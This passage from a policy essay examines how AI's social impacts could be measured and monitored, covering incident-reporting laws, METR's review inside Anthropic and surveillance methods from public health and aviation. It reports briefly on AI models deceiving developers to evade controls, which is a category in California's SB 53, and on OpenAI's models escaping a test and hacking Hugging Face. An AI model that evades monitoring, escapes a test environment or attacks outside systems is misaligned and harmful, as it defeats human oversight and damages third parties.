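Often nobody knows how common the word is in AI-assisted documents. But it can't appear in more than 100 percent of them, so the share of documents that are AI-assisted must be at least 8 percent, the difference between 10 and 2.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used this second approach in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They took more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, projected how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued, and compared this with the actual frequency. Words such as "delves" and "underscores" had risen sharply. The team concluded that authors had used language models for at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts, and for up to 40 percent in some groups of papers.

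The counterfactual is unusually good here, because millions of abstracts from before ChatGPT show how scientists used to write. But it gets worse every year, because newer models overuse different words, authors learn to delete the well-known ones, and people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. The method is also harder to apply to political posts, whose vocabulary changes with the news.

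Such an estimate measures how common AI-written text is, not how it affects readers. If AI helped to write a third of the letters sent to a parliament, the senders could be lobbyists writing under invented names, or citizens who find formal letters difficult. Researchers would have to contact a random sample of the senders to find out.

### Which impacts do people evaluate?

Most published evaluations of AI's "social impact" concern the models themselves. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A topic scored 0 if a report didn't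 evaluate it and 3 if the report explained the evaluation in detail.

Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports an average score of 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations. Part of this gap comes from how the team found its sources. A developer's report scores 0 on every topic it leaves out, but the team found outsiders' papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a paper that ignored bias was unlikely to turn up in the search for bias. The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers leave a lot out than that outsiders cover everything well. The scores also measure how fully each source described an evaluation, rather than the evaluation's quality.

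Coverage varies greatly by topic. Both developers and outsiders most consistently covered sensitive content, which can quickly embarrass a company. Only about 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered them either. Developers have also become less open about their environmental impact. Their average reporting score on this topic fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although the models in the sample also changed. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies reported nothing because the environment had become "a touchy subject".

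Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't measure how much electricity its training used or how much its data workers earned. More independent researchers would not solve this problem unless developers provided the figures.

The study leaves out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality or the concentration of power. A developer may report that its model links certain names with crime, and that report could score 3 for bias. But the developer may not know which landlords use the model or how they choose tenants, and both affect whether anyone with such a name was refused a flat because of it.

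## Who holds the data, and what must they disclose?

An AI developer often doesn't know who uses its model or what happens to them as a result, and the organisations that do know can't see inside the model. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that occasionally sends a refund to the wrong customer. The developer knows how the model and its unreleased versions performed in tests. But if the shop gets the model through a cloud service, the cloud company may process the conversations without the developer seeing them. The shop can read the conversations and compare them with its orders and complaints, but it can't tell whether other shops have the same problem. The marketplace where they all sell might notice, because it receives complaints about every seller.

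An insurer that covers many shops might also notice, but only if the losses are large enough for the shops to claim. A court can order any of these companies to hand over records only after someone has sued, and the parties may settle before the records become public. The customer knows only that the money never arrived, while statistical offices know how many people the shop employs and perhaps whether it uses AI.

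Stein and colleagues describe a similar split in real products. Duolingo, a language-learning company, built one of its products on GPT-4. Both Duolingo and the company that hosts the model receive data on how people use the product, but Duolingo and its users expect the host to keep that data private.

Companies also miss incidents in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services that found people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

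### What governments could ask for

In 2024, Stein and colleagues listed nine kinds of data that governments could start requesting from AI companies. Two years later, the public can get some of them, mostly in incomplete form:

| Data | What is available in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of requests | Companies announce user numbers from time to time, but rarely the volume |
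| Use by sector | Official business surveys; Anthropic's figures by type of task, not by customers' industry |
| Use by region | Microsoft's estimates by country |
| Minutes of downtime | Providers' public status pages |
| Purpose of requests | OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of their own users |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser | Occasional figures |
| Anonymised chats, with users' consent | Collections from volunteers, such as WildChat's million ChatGPT conversations |
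| Declined requests and closed accounts | Companies' reports on individual cases, and some totals |
| Incidents | Trackers based on the news; reports that companies must file by law are mostly confidential |

The companies choose most of these definitions themselves, so the figures are hard to add up. For example, the usual figure for ChatGPT counts weekly users, while the one for Character.AI counts monthly users.

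The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it require businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues suggest both arrangements as models for collecting data from AI companies. A voluntary agreement is more flexible, but the companies that share the most may not be typical. A legal duty to report avoids that problem if officials know enough to ask for the right figures.

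### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but some of the duties have not started yet.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
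| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Throughout the system's life, once the high-risk rules apply | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Within 2, 10 or 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
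| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports from a new oversight office |
| US federal framework | Companies that volunteer | Give the government access to leading models | Up to 30 days before release | No duty to publish |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and most other cases within 15 days.

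High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for such systems until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules until 2 August 2028. So if hiring software unlawfully rejects women today, its provider in practice has no duty to report this under Article 73.

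Article 55 already applies, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. The article sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. They promise to report within the same two, ten or 15 days, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. They also promise to update each report at least every four weeks and to file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

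California's SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

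The fourth kind requires no actual harm, but it excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law.

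New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the state's RAISE Act was tied to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter around the world, and New York's decision is an early sign of this.

The federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order, which creates no duty to report incidents. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

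Deadlines for incident reports generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its products poorly will have less to report.

### A hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly did not occur, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind would have required the models to deceive OpenAI and materially increase the risk of such a catastrophe.

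A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had originally opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. The lawsuit may bring out records that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to file, but collecting them through a court case is slow.

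### Harms that none of the rules captures

The gaps are wider for harms that don't happen on a particular day or that no single company can see:

| Harm | Why nobody has to report it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer young people | There is no incident, and hiring less is legal | Statistical offices and payroll companies |
| People slowly become lonelier or more dependent on AI | No single conversation causes the harm | Researchers who follow the same people for years |
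| Many customers each lose a little money | Each loss is too small to count as serious | The businesses involved and consumer agencies |
| An agent almost deletes a hospital's records | No harm occurred, and the agent deceived nobody | The hospital |
| Criminals run scams with an open-weight model on their own computers | The developer never learns of the scams | Victims, banks and police |

Some of these gaps may be narrower than they look. For example, a European regulator might treat thousands of small losses with one cause as serious harm to property. But someone would first have to discover that the losses had the same cause, which is difficult if each business sees only its own customers.

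Extending the reporting duty to all near misses would probably produce more reports than a regulator could read. A developer's systems may block millions of dangerous requests, and each could count as a near miss under a loose definition. Requiring developers to report totals, with details only for the most serious cases, would be more useful.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Some outsiders have seen far more than these laws require companies to disclose. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team that had been working at the company since August. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.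 The evaluators are supposed to read this material and publish their conclusions.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's access did not include unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

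METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or three times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
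| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could make the speed-up look bigger than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

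### What Anthropic removed and what readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on it. Its report includes a table of what it saw but couldn't describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

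Epoch AI publishes index scores for released models, so anyone can calculate whether Anthropic's public models have improved faster since October 2025. But the scores can't show why they improved faster. The 80 percent estimate and the finding about computing power rest largely on internal data, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

There are some reasons for caution. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future.

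METR's access may have been most useful for comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible but left out how close the estimate was to two.

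This difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

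### Figures on AI that does AI research

METR's assessment covers one company over a few months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to make such evidence regular and comparable. Some measure how much of its research a company has automated. Others compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, or track whether people can still oversee the work.

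Existing benchmarks provide little evidence on these questions because they mostly test software engineering rather than skills such as choosing research ideas. They also can't measure how often human reviewers miss an AI system's mistakes.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect four of the metrics confidentially:

- how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems subvert human control
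- how companies divide their computing power between different uses
- the capital share of research spending, meaning the part that goes to things like computing rather than people

If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, its capital share is 80 percent. That share could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to read the metrics together. A company that lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while its staff find more defects in AI-generated work is more worrying than one where only one of these changes occurs.

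Companies already hold much of this information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources, but time spent on human review is much harder for them to see.

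### Arguments against wider disclosure

Privacy is the strongest argument against publishing conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and deleting the name may not protect someone whose story identifies them. But researchers can answer many questions about AI with aggregate figures. To estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people at risk of self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues needed only the number of relevant conversations each month and the share with a bad response. Providers could publish both without releasing any messages.

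Totals are less useful for studying what happens to people after they use AI. To learn whether heavy users are more likely to lose their jobs, researchers must link each person's AI use to their employment record. Danish researchers already link surveys to government records, and could add AI usage data with participants' consent. However, people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, and may use AI differently once they know researchers are watching.

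Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Rivals could use figures on AI use in each industry to decide where to look for customers. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication might be good for competition. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing only totals across all companies, but totals hide little if there are few companies. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. If five report, each can work out only the sum of the other four. A regulator could also keep the individual figures and publish only the trend.

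Information about misuse can help attackers, because other groups can learn what to avoid from a detailed account of how a company caught one. Companies can reduce this risk by fixing the weakness before they publish, as software companies often do, but nobody knows how to fix some weaknesses. Stein and colleagues also warn that a company that must publish how much misuse it finds has a reason to look less hard. Regulators would need to check how companies search for misuse as well as how much they find.

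A trusted intermediary, such as METR, can read what a company won't publish. But the value of this depends on how independent the intermediary is, and Stein and colleagues point out that industry-funded monitoring in other fields has sometimes been poor. A legal right of access would help, because an evaluator could then criticise a company without risking its access for the next assessment. A rule that someone other than the company decides which redactions are justified would also help.

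Releasing evidence after a delay could make intermediaries more accountable. The evidence Anthropic redacted might help rivals today, but much of it will probably be of little use to them in a year or two, when they have found similar techniques. Publishing it then would be too late to inform decisions about current models, but outsiders could check whether METR had read the evidence correctly and would know how far to trust its next assessment.

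## What does a working monitoring system require?

Someone would have to decide what to count, keep the figures comparable as products change, and act when something goes wrong, even if companies disclosed everything regulators could ask for. For example, a consumer agency might want to know how often AI agents in online shops mishandle refunds, and whether the problem is getting worse.

### What to count, and out of how many

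The agency first needs a written case definition, or two analysts will count different things. Doctors who report flu-like illness to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention count patients with a temperature of at least 37.8°C and a cough or sore throat. The agency could count every refund that an AI agent confirmed but the customer did not receive within 14 days. It should add rulings on borderline cases, because a definition alone may not be enough. The OECD has a definition, yet its monitor labelled a foiled romance scam an incident and a robotaxi that ran red lights a hazard.

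The definition will last longer if it describes the harm instead of the technology. A description such as "the money did not arrive" will still make sense when shops use a different kind of AI. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if incidents were classified by technical method, using categories from before the transformer (the design behind today's language models), most would now fall under "other". Constantly revising the categories would make it impossible to compare old figures with new ones. Each report should also mark its dates as known, estimated or unknown, because analysts need this information to calculate a nowcast.

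Every count needs an exposure figure that closely matches the harm. Suppose the agents handle a million chats in each of two years, but shops let them issue 50,000 refunds in the first year and 200,000 in the second. If 1 percent of refunds go wrong in both years, failures rise from 500 to 2,000, and failures per chat quadruple. An agency that knew only the number of chats would wrongly conclude that the agents had got worse, when shops had just let them issue more refunds. The SORT template helps because it requires analysts to name the relevant exposure before they start counting.

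### Secret tasks that stay the same

The agency may also want to test agents on simulated customers. If the test changes each year, repeating some tasks helps separate changes in the agents from changes in the test's difficulty. Suppose the best agent scores 60 percent this year, and next year's best agent scores 60 percent on a new test. If the two tests share 100 tasks, and the best score on those tasks rises from 50 to 80 percent, agents have improved and the new test is harder. The PISA school tests repeat some questions for the same reason.

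These anchor tasks have to stay secret, because models can learn published ones in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Testing a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to the developer, so the agency would need either a contract that forbids the developer to keep them or a copy of the model on its own computers. The agency would also need enough anchor tasks to measure success rates precisely. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent will usually score between 28 and 72 percent on 20 tasks, and between 40 and 60 percent on 100.

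Anchors no longer measure progress once the best models pass them all, so the agency would have to replace some, perhaps a quarter, in every round. Neighbouring rounds would share three quarters of their anchors, but none of the originals would be left after four rounds. A comparison over a longer period would have to go through every round in between, and each step would add some error. If the typical error is three points per step and the errors are independent, the typical total error is about six points after four steps.

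Critics of monitoring object that companies will improve the indicator instead of the product. Keeping a test secret protects it from this, but companies can still manipulate figures they calculate from their own data. Suppose a company counts 10,000 chatbot conversations as involving users at risk of self-harm, and 1,000 of these get a bad response, a rate of 10 percent. If the company loosens its definition of "at risk" to cover 20,000 conversations, of which 1,100 get a bad response, the rate falls to 5.5 percent although no answer has improved. The best protection is to fix the definition in advance, publish the number of at-risk conversations and the number of bad responses, and have outsiders check a random sample. Using several indicators also helps, because they are harder to manipulate all at once.

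### When the method changes or the model disappears

If a method has to change, the old and new versions should run side by side for a while. In 2025, the Census Bureau could have calculated a conversion factor for every industry if it had spent two months asking a random half of its firms the old question on AI use and the other half the new one.

Before the US government introduced new questions in its monthly household survey in 1994, it ran the old and new versions side by side for 18 months. The first comparison suggested that the new questions would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, but economists later found hardly any effect. Because a comparison can be wrong even after a long overlap, a factor for converting between old and new results needs a published uncertainty range, like any other estimate.

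Trackers that classify news with language models should need little extra computing to run an old and a new model together for a while. The OECD's monitor sorts about 1,000 events a day, so a month's overlap would mean classifying some 30,000 events twice.

Overlap is impossible if the old model is no longer available, as was the case for some models when METR enlarged its set of tasks. A monitoring system therefore needs to archive both models and their answers. Answers take up little space. A year of daily checks on political questions would produce about 11 million answers, which would fill about 33 gigabytes at 3 kilobytes each. Models are harder to archive because companies guard their weights. A company could keep its own retired models and let approved researchers test them. It would also have to keep the standing instructions, filters and tools, because the same weights can give different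 answers without them.

Unlike an archive of researchers' own questions, an archive of users' conversations threatens privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite attacks that recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had aggregated or stripped of names. Deleting the conversations once analysts have counted the relevant cases would reduce this danger, but nobody could then recount the cases under a better definition.

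### Asking the same people again

Companies' records don't show what happened to a teenager's grades, friendships or first job. To study these outcomes, researchers need a standing survey panel that starts before the effects appear, since people can't reliably remember how lonely they were three years ago. The US government plans to start following a new group of young people in 2027. *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, urges the government to add questions about AI before the first round.

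FAI also wants three monthly questions on AI at work in the Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate. Researchers could then compare the jobs, hours and earnings of people who use AI with those of people who don't. But the survey covers only about 60,000 households. Its sample last grew in 2001, and its response rate has fallen considerably in the past decade, according to ARI's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025). If 60,000 workers answered and 120 of them had the same occupation, a 10 percent loss of jobs in that occupation would lower the count by 12, but chance alone can easily move it by 20 in either direction.

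FAI prefers to count jobs using the wage records that nearly all employers already send to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter. Most states don't ask for occupation or hours, and adding these would allow much more precise estimates than any household survey.

This would also partly answer the objection that monitoring burdens small firms, because a shop with four employees would fill in a few more fields on a form it already files instead of completing a new survey. FAI acknowledges that matching payroll job titles to official occupation codes takes work, and suggests language models could help.

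### Published uncertainty

The UK government used to put AI's boost to the economy at £400 billion. In November 2026, its AI minister wrote that this figure came from a report Google had commissioned, according to *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026). The government now expects £120 billion by 2030. Every published figure should come with a range, a description of the method, and the name of whoever paid for it, so that readers can judge it before relying on it.

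Statisticians must also be able to publish unwelcome figures and large revisions without fear for their jobs. President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025 after several disappointing jobs reports (HR Brew, *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact*, 2025). A body that reports on AI will sometimes have bad news for the government that funds it, so its head needs protection from dismissal over the results.

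### Disease surveillance: the same clinics every week

Health agencies track flu through a fixed group of clinics, called sentinel sites, rather than trying to count every case. Each week, the clinics report how many patients they saw and how many of them met the case definition. The number of patients seen gives each case count a denominator, so a burst of news coverage distorts the figures less than it would distort a count of complaints. Laboratories also analyse samples from patients, and the World Health Organization uses results from many countries to recommend the strains for each season's flu vaccine.

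An agency could adapt sentinel surveillance, in which selected clinics report cases of a disease, by paying 300 shops, schools, clinics and law firms to report each month how many cases AI had handled and how many met a written definition of harm. This would burden 300 organisations instead of millions. But harm from AI can be harder to recognise than a fever. A shop may never notice that its AI agent invented a rule and that the customer accepted it. Each site would also have to record the model's version, because a product can change from one week to the next. A company could give the reporting sites better service if it knew which they were, so the agency would have to keep the list secret or regularly replace part of it.

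Sentinel sites are also poor at finding rare harms. If a harm occurs in one of every million conversations and the sites together handle 100,000 conversations a month, about one case will appear every ten months.

### Drug safety: unusual combinations

Drug regulators look for rare harms by collecting reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers and searching them for combinations that appear more often than expected. This is called signal detection. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

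ratio = share of reports on this product that mention the harm / share of reports on other products that mention it

If delusions are mentioned in 30 of 300 reports about one chatbot (10 percent) and 60 of 3,000 reports about other chatbots (2 percent), the ratio of the two percentages is 5. A common rule treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation doesn't require data on how much each chatbot is used, which makes it attractive for AI, but without that data it can't show how common the delusions are.

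Such reports can reveal rare harms quickly. In July 1999, US health authorities suspended a rotavirus vaccine less than a year after its approval, after receiving 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Later studies confirmed the link. Common harms are much harder to detect. Heart attacks are so frequent among older people that reports alone could not show whether the painkiller Vioxx caused them, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 only after a trial found a higher risk. It is similarly hard to tell from reports whether chatbots make their users lonely, because so many people are lonely anyway.

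A chatbot may change several times in a few months, whereas a drug's formula usually stays the same for years. If 30 reports are spread evenly over ten versions, each version has only three, barely enough to meet the usual rule's minimum. Publicity can also create a false signal, for example when a lawsuit over one chatbot prompts hundreds of people to report the same problem with it.

### Aviation: protection for people who report mistakes

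In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The system has received around two million reports, and NASA issues warnings about hazards it finds in them.

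An incident-reporting system for AI, like the one pilots use, would have to keep reports from being used in court. A hospital could then report that an agent had almost deleted its records, and an independent office could warn other hospitals without naming the first. But pilots report partly to protect their licences, and AI engineers usually have no licence to lose. A law would have to offer another incentive, such as lower fines for companies that report promptly.

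The larger difference from aviation is that some people misuse AI intentionally. Protected reports work in aviation because pilots want to avoid crashes too. Someone who uses AI for fraud wants the harm to happen and won't report a failed attempt. To track such misuse, an agency has to rely on victims, banks and AI providers. It should also expect criminals to change their methods once they learn what it looks for.

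### When should an alarm go off?

A monitoring system needs a threshold for how unusual a figure must be before anyone investigates. Suppose an agency checks 40 indicators every month, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. That gives an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a month. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each month is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. If the false-alarm rate for each indicator were 0.1 percent, the agency would average 0.04 false alarms a month, or about one every two years.

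Real changes take longer to detect with the strict threshold. If an indicator's monthly values follow a bell curve, the 5 percent threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and the 0.1 percent threshold is 3.09 above it. A small increase can stay below the higher threshold for years.

Agencies can avoid much of this delay by adding up small deviations over time, a method that disease surveillance has borrowed from factory quality control:

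running total = previous total + this month's deviation − 0.5

The deviation is in standard deviations, and the total restarts at zero whenever it would become negative. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds 5. With 40 indicators, this also gives about one false alarm every two years. The table shows the average time each method needs to detect a lasting increase:

| Size of the increase | 5% threshold | 0.1% threshold | Running total |
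|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 months | 55 months | 10 months |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.6 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 2.6 months |

The running total is much faster than the strict threshold for small increases, and only slightly slower for large ones.

People stop responding to alarms when too many are false. If one indicator a year really changes, the 5 percent threshold produces about 24 false alarms for each real one, while the 0.1 percent threshold produces about one for every two real ones. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume of alerts may already make it hard for companies to balance sensitivity against the work of checking them. An agency could use the 5 percent threshold to decide when an analyst should spend an afternoon checking the data. It could use one of the slower methods to decide when to contact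 a company or warn the public, because shops can't switch off their refund agents twice a month for false alarms.

All these numbers hold only if the agency knows what is normal. If AI use usually rises by half a percentage point a month, another half-point rise is no reason for alarm, so the agency should compare each figure with its expected trend. Estimating that trend requires a long series of measurements made with the same method. If the agency changed methods without using both for a period, it would have to start the series again.

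### Europe's four indicators

*The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) proposes a permanent EU body to monitor AI's effects on employment. The body would belong to the European Commission's employment department, work with the EU's AI Office and vocational training agency, and publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports. Germany's AI Observatory and France's LaborIA already do related work nationally (*Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, 2026).

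Economists, civil servants and civil society groups chose four priority indicators at a workshop in Brussels in June:

| Indicator | Why it could help | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies for junior staff | Hiring can fall long before total employment does | Interest rates, or adverts for jobs that employers don't mean to fill |
| Occupational exposure scores and AI adoption, by occupation | They show where to look for effects | New models, or a change in survey questions |
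| Changes in firms' structure due to AI | Firms can drop junior roles without layoffs | Outsourcing or any other reorganisation |
| Labour's share of GDP | It reflects lower pay as well as lost jobs | Profits in industries that hardly use AI |

Junior vacancies are the best candidate for an early warning because job adverts are available daily, but the data are noisy. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were for jobs that employers never intended to fill. This matters less for a trend if the share stays constant. Unlike the other indicators, the third requires an estimate of how the firms would have changed without AI.

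Goodger and Wierzbicka also want AI companies to give researchers access to usage data, since adoption figures otherwise depend on what people and firms report about themselves. The Commission has so far committed to a high-level expert group whose tasks include finding better tools for monitoring and early warning.

### The UK's AI Economics Institute

The UK already has a dedicated body, the AI Economics Institute, which the government announced in June 2026 (*Introducing the AI Economics Institute*). It is a joint organisation of the Treasury and the technology department, and its chair is the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised "close collaboration", but their joint statement does not commit them to share any particular data.

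In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute promises regular indicators, dashboards for the whole government, and links between public and private data, which would meet several of the requirements for continuous monitoring. A possible weakness is that the institute will publish only "selected analysis" and works inside the departments whose policies its findings may reflect badly on.

In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year to understand how AI will change jobs and industry, and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. If an analyst costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £10 million would pay for 100 analysts, or fewer if it also has to cover surveys and data.

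Close inspection of AI companies may need few staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Examining ten companies twice a year at the same depth would take about 11 people, if the monitoring body could find that many with the necessary skills.

### American plans

The United States has much of the necessary data but hasn't connected it. Beech points out that the Census Bureau has firms' answers about their AI use and records that match workers to their employers, but doesn't link the two. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) recommends linking them, along with ten other steps such as adding occupations to quarterly employment data and standardising the usage data that AI companies publish. The link would show how hiring changes at firms that adopt AI, although those firms may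 differ from others in many ways.

Several bills would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026) would require monthly figures on hiring and job losses by occupation, quarterly figures on firms' use of AI, and a yearly report on the effects. It sets no budget and authorises only "such sums as may be necessary". It would also start a new long-term panel every ten years, which is slow for a technology whose uses change within months.

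A House committee voted 19 to 14 in June to approve a different bill, the AWARE Act. It would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics up to 18 months to start collecting data, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly introduced bill would expand data collection on AI job impacts*. If it became law in January 2027, the first data might not arrive until the second half of 2028.

National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) describes a third bill, which would require listed companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and hiring. Most small firms would initially be exempt, but the data would rely on employers' explanations, which are weak evidence of what AI caused.

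Some existing data are being published less often. Newsroom America reported in September that the Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving its state figures on job openings from monthly to annual publication, which would make them of little use to an agency that checks for changes every month.

### Who has to respond?

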